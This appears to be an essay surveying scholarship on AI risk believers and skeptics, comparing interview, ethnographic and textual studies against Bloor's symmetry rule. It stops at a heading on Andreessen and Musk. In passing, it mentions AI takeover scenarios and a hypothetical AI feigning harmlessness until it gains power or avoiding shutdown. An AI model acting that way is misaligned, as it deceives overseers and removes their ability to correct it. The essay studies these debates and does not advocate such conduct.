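# Uneven Scholarly Attention to AI Risk Believers and AI Risk Skeptics

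## Who is being studied, and what equal treatment would mean

People disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Sociologists, anthropologists and survey researchers have studied who holds which view, how they came to it, and what role their training, employers and friends played. It is less clear whether they have asked these questions equally about both sides.

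In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories that spring for an MIT course paper, *Why They're Worried*, to learn what troubled them about their field. They acknowledge in a footnote that they left out people who disagreed with the letter's caution and people who shared it but disagreed with the proposed remedy. They spoke to one non-signatory, the retired Microsoft vice president Yu-Ting Kuo, but they quote Kuo on deploying AI products and not on the decision not to sign.

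No interview study of people who declined to sign the pause letter appears to exist. This alone is weak evidence of uneven attention. The lack of a counterpart to one student project could be an accident, and researchers have interviewed AI scientists in general, regardless of their views on the danger. Reporters also recorded what some prominent opponents said in public. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for early work on deep learning (the method behind current AI systems), called the pause "a terrible idea" in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Ng pointed to new uses of AI in education, health care and food, and argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that doing so would set a terrible precedent. These objections to the policy don't show how likely Ng thought a catastrophe was, or why, which an interviewer could have asked. Other interviewees would not have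 been hard to find, since more than 1,300 experts signed a letter in July 2023 calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity, according to Fortune (2023).

### The parties to the dispute

An AI risk believer is someone who thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. "Believer" here implies nothing about faith. Other terms for these people often carry a judgment. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating generative AI, reports that some AI ethics researchers call them "X-riskers" or "doomers". The X stands for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. "Doomer" can also be fairly neutral. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* uses it for a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts who think AI could become so capable that things turn out badly.

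There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a substantial chance. James Koppel, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to pursue powerful AI. Someone with that view will act like a believer at odds a colleague might dismiss. Believers also disagree about what the danger is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews in the AI safety community, reports more opposition than expected to the field's traditional views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by AI whose goals diverge from ours.

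An AI risk skeptic thinks the chance of catastrophe negligible or not worth acting on, for whatever reason. That takes in people with little in common, and it helps to separate three kinds:

- Industry optimists are executives, investors and engineers who expect large benefits from AI and treat the dangers as manageable.
- Accelerationists argue that society should develop AI as fast as possible. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is the best-known label.
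- Unconcerned researchers are working AI scientists who do not regard AI catastrophe as a serious problem. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, is a familiar example, and The Decoder cites LeCun in an article on how divided the field has become.

Each kind of skeptic calls for a different explanation. An investor has a financial stake in the outcome, a university scientist may have none, and an accelerationist may belong to a movement. A close study of investors would tell us little about university scientists, so anyone who reports that "skeptics" have had their share of attention has to say which skeptics.

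Public acts such as signing a letter are a poor guide to which camp a person belongs in. Most of the pause letter's signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec heard from did not foresee an apocalypse. Declining to sign did not prove skepticism either. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not sign the pause letter, but Fortune (2023) reported that two months later both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had complained that the earlier letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. An executive who expects great benefits from AI and signs such a statement falls between industry optimist and believer, and any study that sorts people into camps has to decide how to classify such people.

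Where people work is also a poor guide to what they believe about AI risk. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), 1,376 engineers and other experts working on frontier AI at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed an open letter in the summer of 2026. The letter warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would outrun our ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that society might need the option to buy time. At least a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. An outsider who counted everyone at these companies as an optimist would be wrong about many of them, and the anonymous signatures would make it hard to find out which.

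Besides believers and skeptics, the dispute includes present-harms critics, who are scholars and activists who criticize the AI industry for current harms and doubt or oppose the focus on extinction. *Measuring the Machine* collects their reactions to the public letters of 2023. Some accused notable signatories of trying to shut out competitors for financial gain. Others objected that the letters ignored humanitarian and environmental damage already under way, or observed that some signatories ran the companies that could have paused. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one researcher complains that important non-existential risks "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

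Many of these critics think AI is dangerous but disagree with believers about which dangers deserve the effort, so the label "skeptic" does not fully describe them. Many authors who have studied AI risk believers are themselves present-harms critics, and so are writing about rivals for public concern. Their work may be excellent, but they are participants in the dispute as well as observers of it. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), in *Captives of Controversy*, found from their own experience that staying outside a live controversy is difficult even for researchers who set out to be neutral.

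### Bloor's symmetry rule

The best-known standard of fairness for studying such disputes comes from science studies, the social study of science and technology. Shapin (1995) recalls that around 1970 almost everyone accepted that sociology might explain scientific error but denied that there could be a sociology of genuine scientific knowledge. In this "sociology of scientific error", as Scott and colleagues describe it, the researcher accepts the judgment of the most authoritative scientists about who is right, then explains only why the other side persists. Most of the many social studies of water fluoridation followed this pattern. The researchers took fluoridation to be sound, said almost nothing about the scientific evidence that critics raised, and explained the opposition by such things as age, low education, conservative politics, alienation and confusion.

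In 1976 David Bloor, of the Science Studies Unit in Edinburgh, proposed an alternative called the Strong Programme. He set four requirements for explaining beliefs, which the slides for *SOCI 325*, a course in the sociology of science, quote from his book. An explanation should be causal, identifying the conditions that produce a belief, and Bloor expected some of those conditions not to be social. It should be impartial, covering true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures. It should be symmetrical, so that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". And it should be reflexive, meaning that the sociologist's own claims can be explained in the same way.

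Impartiality requires researchers to explain both sides of a dispute, and symmetry requires them to use the same kinds of explanation for both. A researcher who attributes one side's views to evidence and the other's to psychology is impartial but not symmetrical. Reflexivity means that if a present-harms critic attributes believers' fears to their social circle, the same explanation might apply to the critic's own views.

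Bloor later applied the rule to a dispute about how wings produce lift. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26* describes the dispute. German researchers attributed lift to a component of the airflow that they called the circulation. The British used a model in which surfaces of discontinuity sprang from the front and rear edges of the wing, with a wake between them. They knew about the German work but found it unattractive, and did not accept that it was the better theory until about 1926.

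Bloor asked what had sustained both the British and the German views, whereas a sociologist of error would ask only what went wrong in Britain. The leading British figures were mathematical physicists trained at Cambridge, who reasoned from an ideal, frictionless fluid. Nothing could start a circulation in such a fluid, as the magazine *Flying* explains, so a theory that relied on circulation looked illegitimate to them. The Germans were mathematically sophisticated engineers from technical colleges, with different goals and institutions. In *Why airplanes fly*, a review of the resulting book, Schatzberg (2013) notes that Bloor refused to use social factors to explain the British failure but not the German success.

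In *Interview with David Bloor*, Bloor told Briatte (2007) that symmetry calls for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and that it presupposes a difference between the two. Critics have often taken it to mean that all beliefs are equally valid, which Bloor called a misreading. He also rejected the charge that the Strong Programme ignores evidence when explaining how scientists reach their conclusions. An earlier formula by Bloor and the sociologist Barry Barnes, quoted by Future Based, is similarly limited. It says that beliefs are on a par with respect to "the causes of their credibility", which is a separate matter from whether they are true.

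Philosophers had a better objection, which was that they had never thought true beliefs uncaused and had only denied that the causes were social. The phrase "same types of cause" is also too broad. A person who weighed the evidence carefully and a person who never looked at it both have beliefs with causes, and a rule that groups them together loses a useful distinction. This seems right, and it applies to AI. Some people on each side have read the technical arguments and some have not, and reporting only that society shaped them all would not be any fairer. In a workable version of the rule, researchers ask both sides the same questions, including what evidence each person encountered and what they did with it, and accept that the answers may differ.

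The older approach has a further problem when applied to AI, because it needs an authority to say who is wrong. AI researchers have not reached agreement, as the aerodynamicists eventually did. Fortune noted in 2023 that two of the three pioneers whom the press calls the "godfathers of AI" see the technology as a potential source of humanity's downfall. LeCun, the third, does not. A scholar who treats only one side's beliefs as needing explanation has therefore either decided personally who is right or adopted the view of colleagues.

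### Explanation, attention and credence

"Equal treatment" can mean several things, and arguments about the study of AI risk go wrong when people switch between them. Equal explanation means explaining both sides' beliefs by the same kinds of causes, as Bloor's rule requires. Equal attention means studying both sides as much and as closely as each other, for example by interviewing forty people on each side or spending a year on ethnography (research by spending long periods among the people studied) with each. Equal credence means treating both views as equally likely to be true.

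Equal explanation is possible without equal attention or equal credence. Suppose engineers disagree about whether an old dam will hold, and a sociologist who is sure the dam is sound interviews forty of the alarmed engineers and two of the confident ones. She asks all of them about their training, their employers and their reading of the inspection reports, and she uses those factors to explain both views.

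Now suppose she is still sure that the dam is sound, but interviews forty engineers from each camp at the same length. She then writes that the confident engineers had studied the inspection reports and that the alarmed ones had caught their fear from one another. She has given the camps equal attention, but not equal credence or the same kind of explanation. Or suppose she has no idea who is right and would bet on either side at even odds, but talks only to the alarmed engineers and attributes their alarm to temperament. In that case she gives both camps equal credence, but she doesn't give them equal attention or explain their views in the same way.

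So someone can object to how scholars have studied believers and skeptics without thinking that either side is right, or that both are equally likely to be right. Giving the two sides equal credence would itself favor the believers. If a believer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, a person who gives each figure a 50% chance of being right would estimate the risk at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 5%, which most people would call substantial.

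An attention gap (a difference in how much, and how closely, researchers have studied two sides of a dispute) need not be unfair, since a small group may deserve fewer studies than a large one, and a powerful group may deserve more. But the gap may still do harm. With only two confident engineers to study, the sociologist in the valley can formally obey Bloor's rule, but she knows much less about whom those engineers trust and what they stand to lose.

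The first question is whether scholars give AI risk believers and skeptics unequal attention. Answering it is largely a matter of finding the studies, counting them and comparing their methods. The second question, which needs different evidence, is whether unequal attention can by itself distort explanation, by making the beliefs of the side being studied look like products of a social setting while those of the other side look like conclusions from evidence.

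## Studies of people who fear advanced AI

Most research on AI risk believers concerns one community. Its members share an interest in existential risk, in effective altruism (a movement that uses reason and evidence to find the best ways of improving the world) and often in longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Some researchers have studied only the community's publications, while others have interviewed its members or spent time among them. The two groups of researchers describe the community rather differently, particularly how much its members agree.

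### How a community forms around a risk

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton published the study closest to mainstream science studies. They ask how the "AI safety epistemic community" develops and maintains itself. They use "epistemic community" to mean a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and argue that several overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one such group.

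They open with a hypothetical computer science student interested in the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work on the dangers of AI far more capable than people), finds web forums on the subject and decides on a career reducing the risk. The student ends up building language models at a tech company and reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually the student notices that one community has shaped all these decisions and increasingly shapes how governments and the press think about AI.

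Ahmed and colleagues look for this process in four places, according to a talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's technology policy center: online community-building (through career advice and forums), forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers call the community's practices mutually reinforcing. A forecast that very capable AI is close could make a career in safety look urgent, and people who take up that career could write research that later forecasters read.

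Ahmed and colleagues also note that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the organizations and projects that strengthened the community. The fund dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt, but they observe that the community kept going, which suggests that it did not depend on one donor.

Forum posts, forecasts, papers and prize announcements are largely public, so researchers can describe these institutions in detail without much contact with members, though they learn less about individuals this way. Ahmed and colleagues say the student's path approximates a very real one, but only interviews or surveys could show how many members took it, how many were worried before they joined, and how many heard the same arguments and left. A community that changes people's minds can publish much the same things as one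 that attracts people who already agree. The Princeton announcement also mentions an unfinished second project by Ahmed and colleagues, on the working practices of people in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Those practices would be harder to study from documents alone.

The 2024 study is measured but wary in tone. Ahmed and colleagues write that understanding the community's culture is "crucial to evaluating" its claims, which are gaining influence over policy. They are partly right. If fifty forecasters all learned from the same few people, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent forecasters, and anyone relying on the forecasts should want to know that. But the origin of a forecast does not show whether the argument behind it is sound.

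Navaie (2026) coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* to measure some of the field's habits. Nine discussed uncertainty or remaining risk. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. The estimate is rough because one person coded only ten papers, and Navaie's 95% confidence interval for the share with independent verification runs from zero to about 28%. Navaie worked from texts too, but is sympathetic to the field's aims and proposes stricter standards of evidence to help it meet them. So authors who study people only through their writing are not always hostile to them.

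Findings about "AI safety" do not automatically apply to AI risk believers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of the field that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI. Many critics of AI's present harms would qualify. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their work. Ahmed and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing people who share a set of ideas, which comes closer to identifying believers. They leave in-depth study of the rival "AI ethics" community to others.

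Wang soon drew on their description of this community in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) to contrast a California bill aimed at AI disasters with a White House blueprint that put more weight on discrimination and other unintended harms. Wang writes that the community understands safety in terms of existential risks, or "unlikely but highly impactful events". In interviews, members of the community disagree about whether such events are unlikely.

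### The TESCREAL genealogy

In a 2024 paper, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres asked which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists three kinds of material they used, which do not include interviews: primary sources by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and financial ties, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and related movements.

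Their answer is seven related movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and modern cosmists imagine our descendants settling space and becoming, or creating, new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

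Gebru and Torres argue mainly from history. Francis Galton and later eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. A second wave of eugenics appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within a single generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism, which they say twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and they tie the other six movements to transhumanism. They add that the movements have overlapping members, expect either utopia or doom, and have billionaire backers who have given tens of billions of dollars. They also find the old prejudices in the new movements, citing offensive statements by key figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray's work, which they regard as scientific racism.

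Gebru and Torres are openly critical of beliefs about AI, which they explain by their intellectual origins and funding. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that companies use talk of existential risk to avoid answering for harm they have already caused. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they write that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Quotations from prominent people cannot establish that these attitudes are widespread. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds TESCREAL views.

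Using this history to explain fear of AI raises a further difficulty. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023), Torres traced AI "boosters and doomers" to common origins. Torres's grouping includes both Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to advance quickly, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it. If both men inherited the same ideas, those ideas cannot explain why one became afraid and the other enthusiastic. Something else must explain the difference, such as what each believes about controlling a very capable system or what each stands to gain.

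James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, write as left-wing futurists and object to the acronym TESCREAL itself. They agree with some criticisms of the seven philosophies and of the rich men who like them. But they say that each philosophy also has a progressive wing, which the critics ignore, and that the acronym encourages people to see a loose network of ideas as a conspiracy. They also worry that wholesale condemnation discourages the left from thinking about new technologies at all. They were still making this case in July 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

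The charge of conspiracy thinking seems too strong. Most of the seven labels fit Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasonably well, and a critic can point out the overlap without assuming that anyone plotted. The complaint about missing progressives is stronger because it concerns sampling. An author who selects the richest and best-known people associated with a movement may learn little about everyone else in it.

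In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan defends part of the concept. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very soon, and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared commitment to elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects to treating the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of each person in it. Some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Brennan calls such people "not uncommon" but gives no figures, so neither side of this exchange has shown how many people accept the whole bundle.

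Brennan also accuses Torres of mistaking thought experiments for plans. Longtermist philosophers debate whether a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction could justify killing people, but Brennan says they generally regard the argument as a paradox to escape. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who think AI might drive us extinct in 30 years will worry about it more than those who don't, who will worry more about climate change. This view slightly underrates the philosophy, since Brennan also concedes that longtermism can change a person's priorities. But Brennan recognizes that a person may have become worried after hearing an argument about how AI works, which a genealogy leaves out.

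Torres is also harder to classify than the dispute suggests. Brennan describes Torres as a former longtermist who came to see the ideology as deeply harmful and who supports a moratorium on AI research. She also quotes Torres as writing that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate. Torres's view of the danger of technology may be closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's.

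Another reply, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the genealogical method to the critics. It argues that Gebru and Torres's claims about millenarianism echo theological and political debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, including one about Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a long golden age. Bloor's requirement of reflexivity permits this, since the critics' beliefs have causes too. That the method is so easy to turn on the critics is also a reason to give such genealogies limited weight. Most ideas about the future of humanity have religious ancestors if one looks back far enough.

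### Prophecy and apocalypse

The anthropologist Beth Singler, who spoke about AI apocalypticism at a conference in April 2018, also uses religion as her main comparison. She proposed an "anthropology of anxiety", which would record what people fear, what form the fear takes and which cultural influences contribute to it. She compared a group hopeful about AI with one afraid of it.

The hopeful group was a philosophical society that held a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university in 2016. Singler attended, counted at most about sixty people, mostly young white male students, and joined the discussion group for newcomers. One speaker urged the audience to use technology to abolish suffering. When Singler suggested to the newcomers' group that the society's search for an ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like religious talk about a deity, they strongly denied it. She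 still thought that transhumanists draw on religious language, perhaps unconsciously.

Singler studied fear of advanced AI on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's rationalist web forum, mostly by reading it without taking part. Her main example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

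Singler likens the Basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent given what is at stake. She attributes the dread to what she calls "mind out of place". The anthropologist Mary Douglas had linked taboo and fear to "matter out of place", and Singler suggests that a mind in a machine similarly upsets the categories we use to order the world. She doesn't ask whether the fears are justified, and her tone is more curious than hostile.

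Singler met the optimists in person at the conference, where she could put her interpretation to them and report their objection. She mostly only read the worriers' forum, and reading silently gave her no such opportunity. Few believers are afraid mainly because of the Basilisk. They usually worry that a very capable AI will pursue goals that differ from ours, a worry that doesn't depend on simulations or punishment. Singler mentions the forum's work on that problem, under the name "Friendly AI", but gives it much less space. She also reports that 84% of respondents to the forum's 2016 survey held no religious views and that about 30% came from families without any. If these people inherited a religious pattern, many of them must have done so indirectly, through science fiction or the wider culture.

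In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) takes the comparison further, using only texts. Thelot finds six stages in apocalyptic stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. The AI version has all six, with researchers who solve the alignment problem as the rescuers. Thelot infers that the warnings should concern policymakers less and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

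This is a weak debunking explanation, one that tries to lower confidence in a belief by explaining why people hold it. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A warning about a real asteroid could fit most of the pattern, and nobody should ignore it for that reason. Thelot also seems to use the term "instrumental convergence" for a scenario in which an AI pretends to be harmless until it has enough power. Almost any believer could have explained in conversation that the term refers to the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals.

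### What believers say when someone asks

In 2023, Struckman and Kupiec gave signatories of the pause letter a chance to explain themselves. They emailed 143 early signatories, including nearly every one at MIT. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest by filling in a form. The interviewees read and approved the paper's portrayal of them, which guards against misrepresentation but also lets people remove whatever they find unflattering.

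Almost none of these signatories expected the six-month pause that the letter requested. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They and others signed to get attention from the public, regulators and developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

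The signatories' worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses, concentrated power and environmental damage. Critics who focus on AI's present harms also emphasize many of these. Most of the signatories did not expect an apocalypse, so this is only partly a study of AI risk believers.

Struckman and Kupiec mostly report the signatories' reasons for their views and offer little social explanation. Some of those reasons come from long experience with the technology. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), recalled that unexpected behavior was exciting in the early days but less appealing once the systems had moved from the lab to the public. The interviewers are sympathetic, describe themselves as "fledgling computer scientists" and end by wishing that their field would slow down.

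The AI safety community has also studied itself. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 people conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions covered what human-level AI would look like, how it might lead to catastrophe, what to do about it and what mistakes the community had made. Seven people accepted to some degree the usual story of a takeover by AI with goals of its own, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight cannot be counted on either side, because the interviewer did not cover every topic with everyone.

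Alex Turner pointed out that language models usually grasp what a short request means, contrary to older warnings that machines would take instructions too literally. Turner thought an AI would take over only if a human told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more concerned about permanent extreme inequality, at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how societies maintain rules, feared that unreliable AI would destroy trust in institutions such as banks and courts. Wang's phrase "unlikely but highly impactful" fits Belrose's view of a takeover but not that of Yudkowsky, who, according to Brennan, believes that any AGI we built with our current understanding would wipe us out.

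The respondents also disagreed about remedies. Seven emphasized regulation, and two others said they were not enthusiastic about it. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while one supported a pause. Six favored research that tries to reverse-engineer the inner workings of AI models, the most popular direction, but two spoke against it.

Textual studies tend to miss such differences because they naturally turn to the community's most famous writers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Nine of the 17 respondents complained that the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Jamie Bernardi said that those arguments were about an AI reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas current systems get most of their power from huge amounts of training data. A critic who refutes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may be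 refuting arguments that many people in the field have already moved away from.

The interviews also support some of what outsiders have written. Eight respondents thought the field too insular, and two of them wanted more contact with academia, since much of the field's research appears only on its own forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a separate intellectual ecosystem that freed researchers from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. Four respondents thought that members did not think enough for themselves, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many were deferring to others without realizing it. Holly Elmore said that longtermism "was developed basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause", which is as harsh as anything in the outside critiques. Richard Ngo worried that the movement was too intent on gaining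 money and influence, and that outsiders distrusted it as a result.

These remarks fit Ahmed and colleagues' description of a community that recruits, trains and informs its own members. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that those members share a single ideology, since people can read the same forums and apply for the same grants but still disagree about what the danger is.

However, the counts show only that some senior people dissent, not how common dissent is. The interviewer sought a range of opinions, which would tend to exaggerate the disagreement. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization most closely associated with Yudkowsky, was available, so the sample lacks defenders of the view that many respondents criticized.

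The interviewer also didn't ask how each person came to believe in the danger, which a sociologist would probably have asked first. Everyone invited already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding of the world and to avoid deferring to others. This is a good way to collect arguments, but it tells us little about the friends, teachers and employers who may have influenced the respondents. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, describe the channels of influence but don't show what particular people made of the arguments that reached them.

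### Fieldwork in the Bay Area

An ethnographer could study both the arguments and the influences. Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale, has done fieldwork among machine learning researchers and developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Encoding the Future* (Kaplan, 2024), the summary of a research grant approved that April, describes a plan to combine interviews and media analysis with participant observation, in which the researcher takes part in the group's life. The project covers official industry sites and life outside work.

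Kaplan starts with two imagined futures that are spreading among these technologists, one in which humanity flourishes because of AI and one in which AI destroys civilization. Kaplan notes that critics dismiss both as distractions from present problems, and asks how the two futures influence the people who believe in them. Because the study includes both hopeful and fearful people, often from the same workplaces, it is easier to see what separates them. Kaplan is not neutral about the technology, which the summary calls "already impactful—and harmful".

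By 2026 the project had turned to the more specific puzzle of researchers who build some of the most capable AI systems while often describing them as beyond comprehension and control, according to NYU's visiting scholar profile, *Spencer Kaplan*. Kaplan examines how these researchers use techniques from the human sciences and the management of human workers to study and deploy the systems. Someone who says that a system is beyond control and keeps building it may be frightened, resigned, boasting or just stating a technical fact. A published statement rarely shows which, but an observer who knows the speaker and watches them at work may be able to tell.

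Kaplan has also worked for an AI startup. *Spencer Kaplan*, a profile published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, lists a planned internship at Microsoft Research in summer 2026. These connections probably help Kaplan gain access and understand technical talk, but they may also affect the account. The ethnography is still in progress, according to the profile, so its findings cannot yet be compared with those of the textual studies.

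Journalists have reported some of what an ethnographer might hear. In July 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun described conversations at AI events to the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi. One man at a conference workshop told Sun that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI. He was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun did not think most people in the AI labs shared this view, but said it made progress on safety and policy harder. A year of fieldwork might show how many people share it, and whether they admit it to colleagues who worry about what will happen to humans.

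## Studies of AI optimists and accelerationists

Scholars who write about AI optimists mostly rely on what a few powerful people have published. They usually study the executives and investors at the top of the industry and the online movement for effective accelerationism (e/acc). No published interview study or field study of e/acc appears to exist. Sociologists have surveyed, interviewed and observed Silicon Valley's technologists for decades, but they have asked about wealth, work and politics, and seldom about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

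### The techno-supremacy doctrine

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI executives' views. It examines whether these executives trust technology too much, how they respond to worries about AI, and how their writing changed between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina coined the term "techno-supremacy doctrine" for an excessive, often uncritical trust in technology's power to solve complex social problems. He divides it into four parts, each borrowed from an earlier critic of the tech industry: treating social issues as technical ones, looking for a single quick fix, assuming that technology beats every alternative, and having near-religious confidence in what it can do.

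Pérez-Urbina first listed 19 people with direct power over how companies fund and build AI: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of venture capital firms. Pérez-Urbina then searched for their opinion pieces, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words, and found 32. The final sample has two texts each from the seven who had written most and most often: Altman, Andreessen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Pérez-Urbina excluded tweets and podcasts, so Musk and Hassabis are missing.

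Pérez-Urbina then coded the texts sentence by sentence. Some codes mark parts of the doctrine, such as the promise of a utopian future, and others mark responses to concerns about AI, such as dismissing them or proposing remedies. Each code has a weight of 1 or 2, and the counts are per 1,000 words. A text's "adherence" is its points for the doctrine minus its points against. Its "balance" is the smaller of those two totals divided by their sum, and ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

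In the paper's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that overrate efficiency (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, that is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Responses that reinforce the doctrine add 2 points, for a total of 10. If the text also has 5 points against the doctrine, its adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and its balance is 5/15, or about 0.33.

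The average text leaned moderately toward the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Both of Andreessen's were strongly and one-sidedly in favor, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily against it. Ten of the 14 combined a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged some risk but then justified, managed or resolved it in a way that Pérez-Urbina counts as favoring the doctrine. Only Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* mentioned no concerns. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text, but Pérez-Urbina points out that with only two texts per person, this could reflect a different audience or occasion.

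The scoring has a serious flaw as a way to learn why executives are optimistic. A sentence that argues against a concern raises a text's adherence score, and one that proposes a technical remedy raises it twice as much. An executive who gave a good reason to think an AI takeover unlikely would therefore look more doctrinaire. AI safety papers would also score points for techno-supremacy, because most alignment research aims at technical remedies. The definition also includes the word "excessive", but counting sentences cannot show whether someone trusts technology more than the evidence warrants. Pérez-Urbina does warn that the scores do not measure belief and serve only to guide closer reading.

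Pérez-Urbina attributes the rise in enthusiasm to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the talk of safety that followed ChatGPT's release. All of these are plausible, but Pérez-Urbina treats the breakthroughs as a source of awe, when they were also evidence about what AI can do. In arguing that there was a reaction against safety talk, Pérez-Urbina starts from the fact that 18 of the 19 did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and takes this as a sign that they diverged from the prevailing concern. But the 18 include Altman and Hassabis, who signed the later statement on extinction risk.

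Pérez-Urbina is openly critical. He likens the doctrine to a pathogen that can "infect" well-meant efforts and calls the paper "an anti-TSD piece of discourse from a concerned techno-optimist". The study nevertheless distinguishes among its subjects more carefully than most writing on them. It identifies a separate "benign techno-optimism" in texts by Suleyman and Amodei, one that combines high hopes with remedies that are not mainly technical. Pérez-Urbina had no contact with the executives and suggests that interviews or ethnography could test whether the doctrine matches how they see themselves.

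### Readings of Andreessen and Musk

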